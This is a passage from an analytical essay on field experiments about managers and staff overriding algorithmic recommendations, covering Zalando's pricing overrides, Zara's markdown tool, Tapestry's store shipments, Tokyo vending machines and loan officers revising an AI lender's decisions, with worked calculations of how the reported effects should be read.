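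Huelden and colleagues report that blocking overrides raised prices by 30%, but their estimate of 0.305 is in log prices, which corresponds to an increase of about 36%. Managers' overrides had been making these listings about 26% cheaper. Without the extra discounts, units sold fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

It would be easy to read that last figure as profit more than tripling. The researchers calculated it as

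$$\text{relative effect} = \frac{\Delta}{|\pi_0|}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change in profit from blocking and $\pi_0$ is the profit the same listings would have made with the overrides in place. If $\pi_0$ is 10 and $\Delta$ is 23.7, profit rises from 10 to 33.7. If $\pi_0$ is −10, the same $\Delta$ turns a loss of 10 into a profit of 13.7. Both count as a rise of 237%. If the listings had been earning 1,000, the same gain would be only 2.4%.

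In the pilot, $\pi_0$ was probably very small. If each unit costs the firm the same whether or not a manager has discounted it, the changes in units, revenue and profit are consistent only if the overridden listings had been making a profit of about 2% of their revenue or a loss of about 3%. The gain from blocking is then 4% to 7% of that revenue. This calculation is rough, since the mix of products sold may also have changed, but it gives a better idea of the size of the gain than 237% does.

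The researchers also split the pilot's listings into two equal groups by the predicted quality of their overrides, the bottom quarter of all overrides and the second-lowest quarter. With the overrides in place, one group made a profit and the other a loss, but the paper doesn't say which. Blocking the overrides raised profit by 144% in the bottom quarter and by 477% in the second-lowest, although the second-lowest gained 58% less money. Its percentage was higher only because its profit or loss with the overrides in place was closer to zero.

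The published ratios allow a rough reconstruction. If the average gain in the bottom quarter is set at 100, its starting profit or loss must have been about 69, because 100 is 144% of 69. In the next quarter, the gain was 42 and the starting figure about 9. One starting figure was a profit and the other a loss, so they partly cancel and average 30. The average gain was 71, which is again about 237% of 30. If the bottom quarter was the one losing money, as seems likelier, blocking overrides turned an average loss of 30 into an average profit of 41.

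A small denominator also makes a percentage unreliable. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, explains that when the denominator isn't clearly different from zero, the limits for the ratio become infinite. The 477% has a standard error of 377 points, so it's hardly worth quoting. Comparing the two quarters in money is much more precise, because the denominator, the bottom quarter's gain, was well above zero.

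### The full trial: blocking every override

The full trial lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products and five million listings in eight countries. The firm assigned listings at random before it knew which ones managers would override, then blocked all overrides in the treated group.

Huelden and colleagues put the share of listings with an approved override at about 7%, but overridden listings make up only about 2% of the observations in their regressions. The researchers don't explain the difference. Even a firm with complete records can evidently get two quite different revision rates for the same two weeks.

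The table shows what blocking did in both experiments, with the price changes converted from logarithms.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit | 95% interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (lower-ranked half only) | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Full trial, whole range | −0.3% | −5.5% | −3.7% | −3.6% | −9% to +2% |
| Full trial, overridden listings | +15% | −39% | −38% | −12.7% | −29% to +4% |
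| Lower-ranked half of these | +15% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% | −9% to +30% |
| Higher-ranked half of these | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32.1% | −54% to −11% |

Across the whole product range, only the small changes in price and units sold were statistically significant. The trial had little chance of detecting an effect on total profit. If overridden listings supply 7% of profit and blocking overrides reduces their profit by 12.7%, total profit falls by about 0.9%. The standard error was 2.8 percentage points, about three times the size of that loss.

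Revenue fell sharply among overridden listings, but the drop in profit could be due to chance. The estimates in the table subtract differences that existed before the trial, so they are more trustworthy than a simpler comparison that uses only sales during the trial. That comparison gives a profit loss of 30%, which is only just statistically significant, but the treated listings were already earning 22% less than the others before the trial, probably by chance.

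The average combines two opposite results. Blocking the higher-ranked overrides reduced profit by 32%, so these overrides had raised it by nearly half compared with the algorithm's prices. Blocking the lower-ranked ones seemed to increase profit, but the increase was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues report no test of the 43-point gap between the halves. If the two estimates are independent, the gap is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

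The size of the revisions was a poor guide to their effect on profit, as in the car-parts forecast trial. Zalando's managers had cut prices by about 13% in both halves. In the pilot, the discounts in the two quarters were also almost equally deep, but those in the bottom quarter cost the firm more than twice as much as those in the other.

The lower-ranked half of the full trial contains the same kind of override as the pilot, yet the estimated gain from blocking fell from 237% to 10.5%. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample. That may be right, but sample size doesn't explain the drop, because the interval around the 10.5% estimate reaches only 30%. Some of the drop is due to the pilot's tiny starting profit, which made its percentage gain larger. The pilot's discounts were also about twice as deep, and the two experiments covered different countries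 and periods. Blocking a firm's worst-looking overrides may therefore not always produce a gain as large as the pilot's.

### One discount for every country

The algorithm sets a separate discount for each country, while category managers always propose the same discount for every country. Huelden and colleagues compare the managers' approach with that of US retail chains, which often charge the same price in very different local markets. Using one discount saves the managers work, since a product category at Zalando contains 39,000 products on average.

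It can also turn a good idea into a bad override. Suppose a coat sells for 100 and costs the firm 50. In Spain, 10 people would buy it at full price and 12 at 30% off. In Sweden, 1 would buy it at full price and 8 at 30% off.

| | Profit in Spain | Profit in Sweden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price in both | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| 30% off in both | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| 30% off in Sweden only | 500 | 160 | 660 |

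A manager who notices the unsold coats in Sweden has private information worth 110 if the firm can discount the coat only there. If the firm has to discount it in Spain too, acting on that information earns 150 less than leaving the price alone, because the margin lost in Spain outweighs the gain in Sweden.

In both experiments, prices for the same product varied more between countries when Zalando blocked overrides. This confirms that managers made prices more uniform, but it doesn't show how much profit the uniformity cost, because blocking an override removed both the deeper discount and the uniformity. To separate the two effects, Zalando would have to keep a manager's average discount for some products and let the algorithm vary the discount by country.

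### Ranking overrides before they take effect

The ranking in both experiments is based on the predicted margin difference, which is the difference between the profit margins the firm predicts at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. Overrides with the worst predicted margins relative to the algorithm's price rank lowest. Zalando already used a similar measure of pricing efficiency but had never applied it to managers' decisions.

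Huelden and colleagues use the guardrails to explain how a manager's price can have a higher forecast profit than the algorithm's, even though the algorithm uses forecasts to find the most profitable price. The algorithm may predict that a 50% discount would earn more than a 30% discount but be unable to move that far in one week, while a manager can. If the manager agrees that the deeper discount is better, the firm has better grounds for breaking its own rule. The researchers believe this explains why some overrides did so well, but they didn't test it by comparing overrides that broke a guardrail with those that didn't.

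A firm could use the ranking to accept the higher-ranked overrides and block the rest. The full trial allows a rough estimate of the profit. If overridden listings make a profit of 100 when the firm accepts every override, the higher-ranked half must contribute about 54 and the lower-ranked half about 46 for their results to match the average. Blocking every override would reduce the total to 87, while blocking only the lower-ranked half would raise it to about 105.

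Those 5 points are worth roughly 0.3% of the firm's profit, and they come from the estimate that wasn't statistically significant. The full trial therefore gives better evidence for keeping the higher-ranked overrides than for blocking the lower-ranked ones. The pilot gives strong evidence for blocking overrides, but it involved deeper discounts.

The median is also an arbitrary cutoff. In the pilot, blocking overrides in the second-lowest quarter still increased profit, but by less than in the lowest quarter. Neither experiment divided the overrides finely enough to find the rank at which they start to increase profit, and the difference between the two results suggests that this rank varies.

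A more basic weakness of the filter is that it relies on forecasts that don't include the manager's private information. If a manager knows that a style has gone out of fashion but the forecast doesn't account for this, the model will predict good sales at the higher price and rank the override low. The filter would then block a correct override, even though Zalando employs category managers for this kind of knowledge.

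Forecasts are also less reliable at discounts the firm has rarely tried. In *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, a talk about Zalando's system, Gouttes (2024) explains that bestsellers never get large discounts and slow sellers get very large ones. The model has to estimate how a bestseller would sell at half price, and it may base that estimate on slow sellers. Overrides often move prices to such rarely tried discounts. Once managers know about a filter, they may also start proposing whatever passes it. The experiments couldn't reveal this because the managers were unaware of them.

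Huelden later built a guardrail for managers' discounts at Zalando, according to *Portfolio*, Huelden's personal website. The guardrail treated the choice of discounts as a knapsack problem, which means picking the most valuable set of items that fits within several limits. It allowed different prices in different markets, which the managers' own proposals did not. The website gives no figures for the guardrail's effect on profit.

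### What a two-week test can miss

Two weeks is short for a business that plans by the season. A discount sells stock now, and its full value depends on what would have happened to that stock later. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, use a simple formula for this. Ignoring customer returns, it is

$$\text{long-term profit} = \text{profit now} + \gamma \times \text{units left}$$

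where $\gamma$ is the average profit the firm expects from each remaining unit.

Suppose Zalando has 100 pairs of boots. It would sell 50 pairs in two weeks at a manager's discounted price, making a profit of 2 each, or 100 in total. It would sell 20 pairs in the same period at the algorithm's price, making 8 each, or 160 in total. A two-week experiment would therefore favour the algorithm by 60, but the algorithm's price would leave 30 more pairs in the warehouse. The manager's discount would be the better choice if Zalando later had to clear those pairs at a loss of more than 2 each, while selling them at a profit would increase the algorithm's lead. Managers often discount to clear excess stock, so the experiments may have missed part of the benefit of those discounts.

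Overrides can have another delayed effect. *Human in the loop dynamic pricing*, a research summary by the consultancy Charles River Associates, points out that managers' prices change the sales data from which the algorithm later learns. Early overrides can improve that learning. A discount on a product the algorithm would have left alone might provide the data that Gouttes describes as missing, but two weeks is too short for any improvement to show up in profit.

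Substitution between products also exaggerates the measured effect of blocking. If one pair of boots is in the treated group at full price and a similar pair is in the control group with its discount, some customers who would have bought the first pair buy the second instead. This counts as a lost sale in the treated group and an extra sale in the control group. If the firm blocked every override, neither pair would have the extra discount, and some of those customers would pay the higher price.

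Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, prove that in a simple market this can reverse the sign of the result. In their model, an experiment can show a loss when higher prices would increase profit, but a true loss never looks like a gain. It is therefore fairly unlikely that the pilot's gain was really a loss, although the model assumes that goods sell at a profit, and some of the pilot's listings didn't. The 32% loss from blocking higher-ranked overrides is more likely to be affected, because some of it may come from customers moving to similar products that were still on offer.

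It is hard to say how much of Zalando's estimate comes from substitution between products. In pricing experiments at Airbnb, effects of this kind made up at least 32.6% of the estimate, according to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020). Zalando's clusters should have reduced the problem by keeping similar products together, but the firm built them from its staff's knowledge of fashion, and Huelden and colleagues don't measure how much substitution remained between clusters.

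In the full trial, blocking overrides raised prices on the affected listings by 15%, yet the average price across the treated group fell by 0.3%. Huelden and colleagues believe the algorithm lowered other prices to balance the overall price level. If overridden listings were 2% of the total, the other 98% must have become about 0.6% cheaper. The effect of those cuts on profit is missing from the figures for overridden listings, and the figures for the whole range, which include it, are too imprecise to show whether blocking overrides made or lost money overall.

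The adjustment may also have affected the control group. *Tricks from the Trade for Large-Scale Markdown Pricing* (Streeck, Gellert and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando's optimiser handles targets such as a country's average discount. The optimiser adds a penalty for missing the target, then finds the best price for each product with that penalty included. If blocked overrides leave a country short of its target, a higher penalty pushes every product there towards a deeper discount. Unless Zalando ran the optimiser separately for each group, control products would also have become cheaper, and the control group would no longer represent business as usual.

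Three of the four authors worked at Zalando, and the fourth, Tobias Werner, had a fellowship and then a research affiliation there from August 2022 to May 2024, according to *CV Tobias Felix Werner*. The firm had an interest in showing that its algorithm works, although the finding that managers' better overrides are worth keeping does little to serve that interest. The paper gives effects on profit only in percentages, so outsiders can't tell whether the good overrides earn enough to pay for the managers' time.

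The study has been a working paper since March 2024. Birr and colleagues, who include Huelden, still cited it as one in June 2026.

### Fewer manual prices during sales campaigns

Zalando has since reduced the manual part of pricing during sales campaigns, which take up about 35% of the year. Its earlier process combined the algorithm's discounts with manual changes and rules of thumb. Birr and colleagues describe a replacement that forecasts demand by the day and chooses each product's discount $d$ to maximise

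$$\text{LTP}(d) + \alpha \times \text{NMV}(d)$$

LTP is the long-term profit described above, and NMV (net merchandise value) is revenue after returns and tax. A higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on revenue now and leads to deeper discounts.

Pricing managers choose $\alpha$ for a country after seeing what the model predicts for several values. Gouttes gives three reasons for keeping them involved: they are responsible for the financial targets, prices have to fit in with marketing and logistics, and the model lacks some information, such as a competitor's aggressive campaign or a football championship. This design uses the manager's knowledge as an input, much as the car-parts forecast trial did, and the algorithm still sets different prices for different countries. The algorithm also prices each product independently, so one product's discount no longer depends on the rest of the range.

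Birr and colleagues compared the new system with the old one in 23 tests across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024. Profit was 6% higher with the new system (95% interval 0.8% to 11%), while revenue and units sold didn't change significantly. Zalando now uses the system for most of its algorithmic pricing during campaigns. Besides blocking manual changes, the new system had better forecasts and a different objective. The tests changed all three together, so the 6% doesn't measure how much manual changes had reduced profit.

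## Markdowns, store shipments and vending machines: what makes retail staff follow recommendations

Zalando reduced manual pricing by limiting what its managers could change. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, let its managers set any clearance price but changed what its pricing tool showed them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, estimate that the second of two display changes raised adherence among franchise managers by about 9.5 percentage points, from a starting level of 46.4%.

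Two field experiments also examined what makes retail staff follow an algorithm, one at a fashion company that ships stock to its own stores and the other at a vending-machine business in Tokyo. Both measured sales under experimental conditions, so they are better evidence about financial effects than the Zara study, which is mainly about why managers override recommendations.

### How Zara's managers used the pricing tool

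Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the prices and usually changes them weekly. Prices can go down but not up. Within a product group, such as women's basic shirts, all items that had the same regular price must change price together. If two sets of items reach the same price, they merge into one price category for the rest of the sale.

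Before Zara introduced the tool, managers followed a rule of thumb based on how long the stock would last. If a country had 300 coats left and was selling 25 a week, it had 12 weeks of stock, which is too much if the sale ends in eight. Managers generally marked a category down when it wouldn't sell out in time, or when they wanted to merge it with another category so they would have fewer prices to set.

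The tool instead looks for the prices that bring in the most revenue, even if some stock is left over. Suppose 60 of 100 shirts would sell at €20, and all 100 would sell at €10. The higher price earns €1,200 and the lower one €1,000, but a manager who wants to clear the shelves will choose €10.

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool increased Zara's clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' bonuses were proportional to revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the tool but could override it. Franchise managers didn't have to use it.

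Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed about 374,000 decisions on women's clothing over seven sales, from winter 2010 to winter 2013. They counted any difference from the recommended price as an override. They measured the size of a revision as the absolute difference between the chosen and recommended prices, divided by the recommended price. The table shows the results for winter 2010, before Zara changed the display.

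| Winter 2010 sale | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 34 | 22 |
| Manager followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Manager set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Manager set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Average size of revision, all decisions | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| Average size of revision, overrides only | about 30% | about 32% |

The last row is the average over all decisions divided by the share of decisions that managers overrode. Franchise managers overrode the tool much more often, but when they did, they moved the price about as far as the other managers. The whole difference in the revision rate comes from price cuts. Managers often cut prices that the tool recommended leaving alone. Across all countries, the median weekly markdown was zero in the tool's recommendations and about 20% in the managers' decisions.

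As in any such log, a price that matches the recommendation may be one the manager already had in mind. Franchise managers were free to ignore the tool, so some of their "overrides" may be prices they set without looking at the recommendation.

### Old habits and the number of prices to set

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think managers were still using the old rule of thumb, which would be status quo bias, a preference for the familiar. They tested this with a two-step regression that estimates whether a manager overrides a recommendation and then by how much, allowing for differences between countries, product groups and weeks.

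Managers overrode a category's recommended price more often, and by larger amounts, when its stock was selling slowly. For each extra week that the stock would last at the current rate of sales, the probability of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points in own-store countries and 1.0 in franchises.

Managers who worry too much about leftover stock would behave this way, but so might managers with private information. Zara's tool had the stock and sales figures, but a manager might have had a better idea of why a product was selling slowly and whether it would recover.

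Private information is a harder way to explain why managers merged price categories. When they overrode the tool, they typically left a product group with one fewer price category than the tool recommended. The 2008 pilot had shown that merging categories too quickly was a mistake and that a wider range of prices earned more. But merging saves managers work. If a manager merges two categories in the third week of a 12-week sale, they have one fewer price to set in each of the remaining nine weeks.

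Managers had good reason to want fewer prices because the 20 product groups began the winter 2010 sale with more than 200 price categories. In own-store countries, each additional category in a group raised the probability of an override by 2.6 percentage points. Accepting the recommendations would have been less work that week, but it would have kept the categories separate and left managers with just as many prices to review the next week.

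For franchise managers, by contrast, each additional category lowered the probability of an override by 1.5 percentage points, although the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that these managers relied on the tool for difficult cases. Own-store managers all worked at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where they could compare themselves with one another, and may have felt they had to prove their worth when the job got harder. The study can't test this explanation, but the two groups responded in opposite ways, so a firm can't assume that a heavier workload will make its staff rely more on an algorithm.

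### Revenue feedback and a reference point

Zara made two changes to counter the managers' focus on stock. In summer 2011, the tool began to display a revenue measure called $Y$:

$$Y = \frac{\text{clearance revenue so far}}{\text{initial stock valued at regular prices}} \times 100$$

If a country starts the sale with stock worth €1 million at regular prices and has taken in €300,000 so far, its $Y$ is 30. The stock's starting value is fixed, so raising $Y$ means raising revenue.

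Managers could now see their $Y$, but they may not have known whether 30 was good or bad. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own $Y$ for the same product group and week of the previous year, so a manager with a $Y$ of 30 could see that it had been, say, 34 a year earlier.

Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no untreated group. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore compared the change in adherence in franchises with the change in own-store countries. Displaying $Y$ alone had no clear effect. After Zara added the reference point, franchise adherence rose by 9.4 to 9.6 points relative to own-store countries, which closed most of the gap between them. The estimate barely changes when the researchers compare each country with itself over time, so it doesn't simply reflect the arrival of new countries as Zara expanded.

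Own-store countries are an imperfect comparison, because they got the new display too and their managers had helped to design it. If the display also raised their adherence, the estimate for franchises would be too low. There is little sign of this, since own-store adherence hardly moved after either change once the researchers allowed for experience with the tool. A bigger worry is that something else may have changed for franchises in 2012, which this kind of comparison can't rule out.

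Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since managers with unusually low or high adherence tend to move back towards their usual rate whatever the firm does. Adherence in the highest quarter also fell by 16 points after the first change, which had no clear effect on average. These figures therefore don't show that a reference point puts off managers who already follow the tool.

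The average rise also doesn't establish that managers trusted the tool more, because the study uses records of prices and didn't measure attitudes. The new display compared managers' revenue with last year's but didn't explain how the tool arrived at its prices. If the display made them care more about revenue and less about leftover stock, they would have chosen prices closer to the tool's even without its advice, and they may have trusted it no more than before.

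Another possibility is that more franchise managers began to use the tool because the new display reminded them it existed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca reject this because the first change should have been just as good a reminder. Their argument is reasonable, but a record of who opened the tool would have been better evidence. A lighter workload or a greater sense of control can hardly explain the rise, because managers had just as many prices to set, more numbers to read and the same freedom to override.

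### Whether higher adherence earned Zara more

Revenue, measured by $Y$, and adherence were both higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. But the clothes, the weather and the economy had all changed in the three years between the two sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe their results on the two changes as preliminary, and they disguised the values of $Y$, so outsiders can't work out how much revenue rose.

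Managers who overrode the tool more often also earned less revenue, according to *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, an IESE Insight article from the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works. But the overrides may not have caused the lower revenue. The study also found that managers overrode the tool more when stock was selling slowly, so a country having a bad season would have many overrides and low revenue even if the overrides did no harm.

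The best evidence on money is still the 5.8% from the pilot. It measures the benefit of introducing the tool, not the cost of the overrides managers made two years later. Some of those overrides may have been good, as the higher-ranked half were at Zalando. To find out, Zara would have had to apply the recommended price to a random share of overridden categories.

Revenue is a fairly good stand-in for profit here. Zara had already paid for the clothes, so any extra clearance revenue would be mostly profit, apart from what the firm could have got for the leftovers after the sale.

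### Store shipments: the algorithm that staff couldn't question

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at a fashion company with allocators, the employees who decide how many units of each product to send to each store. When allocators felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from an algorithm they couldn't interpret than from one they could, and they got better results. So an algorithm that managers can understand may not reduce overrides, even though some of Zalando's managers overrode theirs because they couldn't see how it worked.

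The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's MIT Sloan article *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a simple algorithm that took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, a machine-learning model made the recommendations using 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

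DeStefano and colleagues carried out 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom were allocators, to find out why the simple algorithm had done worse. They call one reason "overconfident troubleshooting". When the simple algorithm recommended a surprising number, allocators made up a story to explain how the sales figures had led to it, found fault with that story and overruled the algorithm. An allocator might decide, for example, that one of the three weeks had been a fluke and send fewer bags. They couldn't do this with the machine-learning model because they couldn't trace how it had reached its answer.

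The other reason was that allocators knew their colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing", in which people who are unsure what to do take guidance from others with similar experience. Brown reports that allocators accepted more of the model's recommendations only because of the combination of their colleagues' involvement and their own inability to question the model.

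Other research makes the point about colleagues more believable. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field study in which ride-hailing drivers were less likely to go where an algorithm sent them if other drivers were doing something else. It also describes an experiment in which people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise.

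Still, the two algorithms in the experiment differed in more than how easy they were to understand. The simple one ignored promotions and holidays, so an allocator who knew that a promotion was about to start had a good reason to overrule it. The same allocator had less to add to the machine-learning model. Some of the difference in acceptance may reflect this difference in information rather than overconfidence.

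The difference in results also has two possible sources: how often allocators overrode each algorithm, and how good its recommendations were. Suppose the company would earn 100 per shipment by always following either algorithm, and each override loses 10 on average. If allocators override the simple algorithm 60% of the time and the machine-learning model 40% of the time, the company earns an average of 94 with the first and 96 with the second. The gap would be the same if allocators overrode both at the same rate and the machine-learning model's recommendations were worth 2 more per shipment.

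DeStefano and colleagues favour the first explanation because they judged that the two algorithms performed similarly. According to Brown, allocators who overruled the simple algorithm in such situations had more frequent stockouts, sold fewer items and brought in less revenue. If the two algorithms were equally good, overriding the simple one reduced the company's sales.

Unlike at Zara, the researchers measured sales results within the experiment. They did not measure profit, which also depends on the cost of shipping and of marking down unsold stock. An override in one half of the experiment could also have left stores short of stock in the other half.

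The interviews suggest that allocators did trust the machine-learning model more, but much of this was trust in the colleagues who had worked on it. They also had less chance to dispute its recommendations. A company that bought an equally opaque model, which its own staff had not helped to build, might see no improvement in acceptance. To separate the causes, a company could give all allocators the same recommendations and randomly vary whether they see how the algorithm works and whether they learn that colleagues helped to build it.

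Despite this result, telling staff which inputs an algorithm considers may help. The special-issue overview also describes laboratory experiments in which people made better use of their private information once they knew this. For Tapestry's allocators, a note that the three-week average ignores promotions might have been more useful than the formula, because it would have shown them when they had information to add.

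### Vending machines: using workers' own forecasts

Allocators at Tapestry knew that their colleagues had contributed to the algorithm. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports an experiment in which workers at a Japanese vending-machine business contributed to one themselves. Kawaguchi developed an algorithm that recommends which drinks each machine should sell. On average, workers were reluctant to follow it, but they became more willing once it used their own sales forecasts.

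Each week until the end of the season, an algorithm selects drinks for each vending machine, then updates its estimates based on what sells. It increased revenue in a simulation but not in the field, because workers mostly didn't follow it, according to a research summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023).

The workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, but they said the main reason they didn't follow the advice was the extra work, according to an earlier summary by HKUST (2022). Workload has a different effect here than at Zara, where a manager can accept a recommended price without leaving the screen. A vending-machine worker has to replace one drink with another to follow a recommendation, so overriding the algorithm can mean leaving the machine as it is. A high revision rate in such a job may reflect the effort of making changes more than workers'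 opinion of the algorithm.

To involve the workers, Kawaguchi asked them to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. Workers' forecasts should be most useful for new drinks, because an algorithm that learns from sales has no data on them yet.

A simplified version shows how such a forecast fades as data come in. Suppose a worker expects a new tea to sell 30 cans a week, and the algorithm treats that forecast as if it were worth two weeks of data. If the tea actually sells 20 cans a week, then after $n$ weeks the estimate is

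$$\frac{2 \times 30 + n \times 20}{2 + n}$$

The estimate starts at 30 and falls to 25 after two weeks and 22 after eight. The worker's influence on the recommendations is large at first but becomes small, so an overly optimistic forecast does only temporary harm.

Adherence may have risen only because the algorithm now recommended more of what workers would have chosen anyway. Or workers may have accepted advice they disagreed with because they had contributed to it. A firm could test this by asking all its workers for forecasts, using only some workers' forecasts, and comparing how the two groups respond to recommendations that contradict their own view.

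The special-issue overview lists Kawaguchi's experiment as an example of reducing algorithm aversion by giving people more control, but workers already had control over the machines because they could reject any recommendation. Integration also gave them influence over the advice. They may well have felt more in control as a result, but they still had the extra work of changing the drinks, which may be why HKUST's 2023 summary describes the improvement as slight.

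High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the algorithm's original advice, but more likely to follow its advice once it used their predictions. Good workers presumably have more private information, so they lose more by following an algorithm that leaves it out, but pride would produce the same pattern. These comparisons between workers are also less certain than the main result, because Kawaguchi couldn't randomly assign ability.

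Kawaguchi also found that workers followed the algorithm more where sales were volatile. (HKUST's 2023 summary reports the opposite.) Volatile sales are harder for a person to predict, so this may be a sensible way to use the advice. But workers avoided using it on the busiest machines, which limits how much adherence can raise revenue. If two of a worker's ten machines bring in half the sales, and the worker follows the algorithm only on the other eight, the adherence rate is 80% but the algorithm influences only half the revenue.

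Kawaguchi measured sales in the field, and the effects on sales were largely similar to the effects on the choice of drinks. Where workers barely changed the drinks, revenue also barely changed, so the lack of a gain is weak evidence about whether the algorithm's advice was good. If the advice changes the drinks in 10% of machines and raises revenue on those by 5%, total revenue rises by only 0.5%, which could easily go undetected in an experiment.

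The simulated gain, though, may overstate what the firm lost through its workers' reluctance. The simulation may have been too favourable to the algorithm, and workers may have refused the advice where it was worst. It was also a gain in revenue, before subtracting the cost of the extra work. If changing a drink takes ten minutes and adds less to profit than the worker's wages for that time, the firm is better off when the worker ignores the recommendation.

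## Loans and investment advice: revisions by lending and bank staff

At a small-business lender in China, an AI recommends a decision on every loan application, and a loan officer makes the final one. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimate that officers' decisions on 18,490 loans earned more than the AI's terms would have, by an average of 0.2% of the amount borrowed.

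That small gain depends on what the researchers assume about the loans the AI recommended rejecting. Their study isn't an experiment, so nobody observed what any of the loans would have earned on the AI's terms. This makes the average much less certain than those from the car-parts trials, but the lender's records offer more evidence about why some revisions are better than others.

### How officers review the AI's recommendations

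The lender's officers made loan decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers from other financial institutions and gave them the final say over the AI.

The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including central-bank credit records and data on the applicant's spending. It recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, suggests a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The firm assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer, the employee who helped prepare the application.

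Officers typically lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at a lower rate:

| Average per approved loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (estimated for the AI) | ¥12,109 | ¥13,153 |

### Estimating what the AI's terms would have earned

Chen and colleagues took their measure of profit from *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans assessed by people. The experiment did not compare the algorithm alone with people who revise its recommendations.

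The profit on a loan is the present value of everything the borrower pays back, minus the amount borrowed. The researchers discount the payments at the rate Chinese banks charge one another. They then calculate

$$\text{officer's contribution} = 100 \times \frac{\text{actual profit} - \text{estimated profit on the AI's terms}}{\text{amount borrowed}}$$

For one loan, the AI recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000 and repaid it over the year, and the lender made ¥5,933. The researchers assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule. At the AI's higher rate, ¥50,000 would have earned ¥3,491. The officer's contribution is the difference of ¥2,442, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

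All of that gain comes from lending more. The AI's terms would have earned 7.0% of the amount lent, compared with 5.9% for the officer's. In the table's averages, officers likewise approved 27% more credit but earned only 9% more profit. If the lender's money is scarce, or costs more than the interbank rate, the extra lending is worth less than estimated.

It is harder to say what the AI's advice would have earned when it recommended rejection. Suppose the AI had recommended rejecting the loan in the example. There are at least three possible comparisons:

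| What the lender does instead | Officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Makes the loan anyway, on the AI's suggested terms | 2.4% |
| Lends the AI's suggested amount to someone else at 14.5% | about 2.8% |
| Lends nothing | 5.9% |

The December draft priced rejected loans at the AI's suggested rate. The 2026 version assumes the lender gives the money to another borrower at the previous month's average rate. This lowers the average interest rate on the AI's side from 18.15% to 16.39%. If the money is outstanding for about half a year, as in the example, this reduction equals a little under 1% of the amount lent, which is enough to turn a small loss for the officers into a small gain.

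The main assumption is reasonable if the lender has other borrowers waiting. But the estimate assigns the replacement borrower the rejected applicant's repayment record, so it can't show whether that borrower would have been a better risk. If the lender had money to spare, following the AI would have earned nothing on these applications, and the officers' average contribution would be much larger than 0.2%.

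The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher rates. Chen and colleagues note that officers may charge less because other lenders compete for the same customers. If a borrower would have gone to another lender, the AI's terms would have earned nothing, so the estimate overstates their value.

However, the profit formula doesn't subtract the cost of collecting late payments. The lender's staff may phone or visit the borrower, contact relatives and business associates, and finally sue. The lender almost always gets its principal back, but if the loans that the AI recommended rejecting needed more of this work, the estimate makes the officers' decisions look more profitable than they were.

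Officers' contributions also varied widely from loan to loan. In Chen and colleagues' May 2026 slides, the median contribution was 0.18%, and the contribution was positive on 57% of loans. Even after the researchers capped extreme values, contributions ranged from −24% to +11%.

In many of the worst cases, officers probably lent far less than the AI recommended. If the AI suggests ¥200,000, the officer allows ¥50,000 and the loan earns 8%, the lender makes ¥4,000 instead of ¥16,000, a shortfall of 24% of the amount borrowed. Raising the limit on a profitable loan nearly always increases the officer's estimated contribution, because the estimate assumes that a larger loan is no more likely to go wrong. Chen and colleagues find that officers contributed more when they raised the amount, but the method of calculation partly produces this result.

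### Why approving rejected applicants isn't a sign of distrust

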